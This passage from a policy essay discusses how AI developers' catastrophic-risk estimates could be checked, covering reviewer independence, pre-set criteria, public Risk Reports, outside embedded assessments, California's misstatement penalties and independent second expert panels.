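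Even an independent organisation may avoid unwelcome results if it hopes to be hired again. Anthropic recognises this problem in its rules for outside reviewers. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, and their income and reputation must not depend entirely on AI developers continuing to work with them. The same rules would suit the organisers of an expert panel.

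Developers could also publish the question, the criteria for choosing experts and the method of combining answers before anyone gives an estimate. They have tried setting rules in advance only for capability tests. OpenAI decides beforehand what test scores would suggest that a model may have reached a new tier, although its final decision also considers other evidence. Anthropic's policy leaves open which tests will count, so that its methods can improve. That flexibility is reasonable in a new field, but it prevents outsiders from knowing whether a developer chose its tests before or after seeing the results.

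Rules fixed in advance are of little use if the developer can change them when they become inconvenient. SaferAI's review found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, but it records the changes in a public log. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain promises it will not keep, but warns that competitors may use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

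Publishing the reasons for an estimate would help outsiders find convenient assumptions, and Anthropic partly does this. It plans to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, disclose when it has removed a passage, and give full versions to at least 200 employees. GovAI considers the reports valuable for transparency but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". The reports' reasoning supports ratings in words rather than numbers, so a critic who disputes an assumption cannot calculate how much changing it would alter the risk. A developer using an elicited probability would also need to publish every expert's answer, including those from panels whose results it decided not to use.

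Developers are now testing outside audits more seriously than any other remedy. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations that would examine its work from the inside. The arrangements cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and dispute resolution. The assessors can publish their own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. A delay makes sense if a report describes an unfixed security flaw, but it could also mean that the public learns of a problem only after a model is in use.

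Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if a Risk Report covers a model able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research and leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, can request a review in other cases and must approve the reviewers. The reviewers receive an almost complete version of the report and can freely criticise the company's conclusions but not overrule them. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

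California's law also penalizes developers for making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This should deter a company from inventing a figure. It would probably not apply to a company that published the sincere opinions of three well-qualified but optimistic experts, because each of the company's choices could be reasonable on its own.

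An auditor can establish whether a developer followed its own procedure without learning whether the procedure gave the right answer. Anthropic, for example, commissions a yearly third-party review of procedure, not outcomes, while OpenAI's assessors examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Putting the same question to a second panel that the developer did not help choose would test an elicited probability more directly. SaferAI's panel cost about $10,000, which a frontier developer could easily afford. If the second panel's estimate were ten times higher, the regulator would know how much the result depended on who chose the experts.
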